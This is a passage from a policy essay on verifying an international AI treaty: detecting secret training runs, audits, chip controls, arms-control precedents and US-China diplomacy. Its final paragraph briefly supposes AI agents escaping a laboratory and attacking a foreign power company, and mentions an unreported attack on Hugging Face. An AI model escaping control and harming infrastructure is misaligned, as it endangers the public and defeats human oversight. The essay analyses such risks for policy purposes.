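| 10²⁶ | 131 | 2,600 | 6,700 |
| 10²⁷ | 1,313 | 270 | 800 |

The American workplace-safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year, so catching a run of 10²⁶ operations this way is affordable. Enforcing the draft treaty's limit would be too expensive, because a run of 10²⁴ operations would need only one or two of these small sites. By the same formula, inspectors would have to make roughly 90,000 to 110,000 visits a year.

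MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* suggests that evidence found at one site could expose the rest of the network, though the operator could disguise the traffic. Each additional site also needs electricians, technicians and a cooperative host, any of whom might reveal the operation.

Parshall's method helps a government enforce the law against companies and criminals on its own territory. It assumes the electricity records are accurate and the chips draw power from the public grid. A state that wants to cheat can falsify the records, warn the host before a visit or generate its own power. Foreign inspectors would need the right to choose sites themselves and arrive at short notice, which a secretive government would probably resist.

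### Checking what known data centres do

Koonin is right that a data centre training a language model looks from outside like one forecasting the weather. Inspectors therefore need a way to check what the chips in a declared building are doing, ideally without learning a company's secrets.

One way to detect secret training needs only a power meter. During training, chips repeat the same cycle of calculating and sharing updates, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether a meter could detect this rhythm when an operator claimed to be only running finished models. In the tests, the best disguise escaped detection about one time in seven after a day. It also needed 93% more compute to train an equally good model, so a cheat using it would progress at about half speed. Real operators may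 invent better disguises than those tested.

Another approach requires the operator to record every calculation and commit to that record before inspectors choose which parts to check. The inspectors rerun a random sample on computers they trust and compare the results. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, published by MIRI, proposes such a system. Suppose a secret training run requires 300 false entries and inspectors check 1% of all entries. Finding one false entry is enough to expose the cheating, and the chance of missing all 300 is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

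A failed check doesn't prove cheating. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* notes that a mismatch can also come from faulty software or a cosmic ray that changes a number in memory. A government that cheats could therefore blame a malfunction each time it is caught, but the agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every malfunction as cheating.

Checks built into the chips could report their location or stop them from working without a licence. Existing chips would need new software to do this, and Scher and colleagues doubt that the software would withstand a determined state. It would be more useful against private smugglers.

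These checks also cover rented compute if the country hosting the data centre has joined the treaty. If it hasn't, a member could run forbidden training there as an ordinary customer. To prevent this, the coalition would have to keep chips out of countries that refuse inspection, but the record of American export controls suggests some chips would get through.

### Research is harder to watch than chips

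As algorithms improve, a number of chips that a treaty permits can become enough to train a dangerous model. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁴ in about two and a half years. At the threefold rate that Scher and colleagues use, that reduction would take just over four years. Inspectors would need to find ever smaller sites to prevent the same danger, and according to Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis, they would fail at this before they failed at tracking new chips or supervising known ones.

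This is why the draft treaty bans some research. But a small group with a few chips can work on algorithms, and satellites can't detect that work. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, so governments could interview them, watch where they work and protect those who report violations. People in open societies would object to such surveillance, and it would be least reliable in a country where talking to foreign inspectors can end a scientist's career. Automated researchers would weaken it further, because they have no colleagues or families who might notice what they are doing.

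New methods could also let people train dangerous models on thousands of ordinary computers. Baker and colleagues (2025) warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that this would undermine checks focused on AI chips. Inspections are therefore most useful while advanced AI needs large amounts of specialised hardware. Koonin's claim is mistaken for now, but it could become true if algorithms keep improving.

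### What happened with earlier weapons

Three arms-control treaties show what inspections and penalties can achieve when a government breaks its word:

| Treaty | Inspection | Enforcement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970 | The IAEA checks declared sites and can ask to see others | UN sanctions, and sometimes sabotage or bombing by other states | Nine countries have the bomb |
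| Biological Weapons Convention, 1975 | None | Complaints go to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto | The Soviet Union ran a vast secret programme |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | Inspectors check declared sites, and any member can demand an inspection elsewhere | The treaty's council can recommend sanctions and refer cases to the UN | Members destroyed their declared stocks, but Syria went on using chemical weapons |

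President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. The number stayed far lower, partly because of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and partly because many countries relied on American protection. Inspectors detected signs that North Korea had made more plutonium than it admitted, but North Korea refused the special inspection they requested, later left the treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. Detection worked, but the penalties were not enough to make North Korea give up its weapons.

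Other states went further against Iran. Scher and colleagues recount the sanctions that preceded the 2015 nuclear agreement, the Stuxnet software that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American airstrikes of June 2025. Governments can evidently use force to uphold a ban when they care enough about it. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so it is a poor guide to how they would treat China or the United States.

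The Soviet Union helped draft the ban on biological weapons and then expanded its own programme. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at institutes that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed bad meat. American officials suspected the truth, but the treaty gave them no way to send inspectors. A Soviet scientist who defected in 1989 revealed much of the programme, and President Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

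Syria joined the chemical weapons treaty in 2013 under the threat of American airstrikes and surrendered about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. UN-backed investigators later blamed its government for a sarin attack in 2017, and Russia then blocked the renewal of their mandate. Inspections and a threat of force removed most of Syria's declared arsenal, but a powerful ally protected the government from further punishment.

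Inspectors can find and visit a large data centre, as they can an enrichment plant, but secret research on algorithms could stay hidden like the Soviet laboratories, which survived for years because they looked civilian and nobody could inspect them. An AI treaty would probably work best if it focused on large sites and assumed that some research would continue in secret. The historian Niall Ferguson, whom Koonin cites, sees the Cold War as a reason for the United States and China to pursue AI arms control quickly. Koonin himself concludes from the record that "nations comply when compliance is cheap and defect when it is not". Negotiators can respond by giving states less to lose from complying and more to lose from cheating.

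### Making cheating a bad bet

Parshall sets out the choice facing a state that would lose the benefit of cheating if someone caught it. Cheating pays only if

*chance of being caught < gain ÷ (gain + penalty)*

As an invented example, suppose that a secret model would be worth $300 billion to a government, and that getting caught would mean losing the model and paying a $100 billion penalty. Cheating is worthwhile unless the chance of being caught is above 75%. If the penalty rises to $300 billion, any chance above 50% is enough to deter it. Stronger penalties can therefore make up for weaker inspections. But a state that expects AI to bring military dominance may value the gain so highly that even a 95% chance of being caught doesn't deter it.

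Trade restrictions are one penalty short of war. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue that China will never accept a slowdown that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States should seek a mutual deal and threaten to throttle trade if China refuses to sign. Advanced chips are an obvious thing to withhold.

The threat of tighter chip controls gives China a reason to sign a treaty only if signing would bring relief from them. If Washington tightens the controls whatever China does, as Anthropic wants, Beijing has less reason to sign. Washington must also be willing to carry out the threat, which is in doubt because it restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China and then allowed them again within months. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, describes American policy as pulled between making deals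 with China and enforcing controls strictly, and expects something in between. China can also retaliate, as it did in 2025 by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that many foreign manufacturers need.

Governments could partly solve the problem of ambiguous evidence by agreeing beforehand which warning signs trigger which response. For example, three unexplained mismatches in a month might require an inspection within five days, and refusing the inspection might automatically suspend chip deliveries. Neither side would then have to prove the other's intentions before acting, and an honest government would know how to clear itself. The thresholds need to be set carefully, because faults are common in large data centres and frequent false alarms would teach everyone to ignore the warnings.

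Countries can also begin with narrow bans that they have little reason to break. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that a human, not AI, must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) treats this as a starting point for further cooperation. The agreement has no inspectors, but it can still hold because neither government gains much from letting AI start a nuclear war.

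The most useful narrow ban against misuse might cover open-weight models that could help someone make a biological weapon. Scher and colleagues list shared American and Chinese standards for such models among the steps governments could take now. China's rulers have as much to fear from a terrorist's pandemic as America's do, so each country benefits from restraining its own developers. Compliance is also unusually easy to check, because anyone can download a published model and test it. By then it is too late to recall the model, but the test would show whether the other government was keeping its promise. Testing before release is sometimes possible too, as a Chinese developer allowed in the joint British and American test of Kimi K3. Such a ban wouldn't stop either state from building biological weapons itself.

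### Where the United States and China stand

When Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, AI was on the agenda, though the Townhall opinion column *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) listed trade, Taiwan and Iran as the headline items. In November the administration announced its new rule on rented chips shortly before the two leaders were due to meet again. *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole* (Wang, 2026) reports that the rule gives the commerce secretary wide discretion over which buyers need extra safeguards. This discretion could help in bargaining, but it also makes it harder for China to know what it would gain by cooperating.

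China's foreign ministry called Amodei's September essay on slowing AI "fearmongering", and the state-run Global Times called it a "Cold War script". *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) argues against reading these reactions as a refusal to cooperate. It finds that the official attacks mostly concerned Amodei's treatment of China, including his call for tighter chip controls, and contained little about slowing down. Similar statements from American AI leaders over the summer had attracted some Chinese press coverage but no official response.

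Chinese engineers and policy experts were sceptical, as were many Americans. Some doubted Amodei's motives and others doubted that a slowdown was feasible. Some influential policy advisers told Sheehan and Zhuang of their growing concern about the most advanced AI and their interest in slowing it as one response. These private remarks don't amount to government support, and outsiders can't tell how much influence the advisers have. But the remarks suggest that an offer without the chip controls might be better received, though Amodei thinks America needs those controls to be able to slow down safely.

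A hotline for AI incidents would demand much less of both sides, and Scher and colleagues include one among the measures governments could adopt immediately. If agents escaped from an American laboratory and attacked a Chinese power company, the Chinese government might mistake the attack for an act of war. With a quick call, American officials could explain the accident and help engineers stop it. But the American government would first have to know about the escape, and in July 2026 California's law did not require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face.
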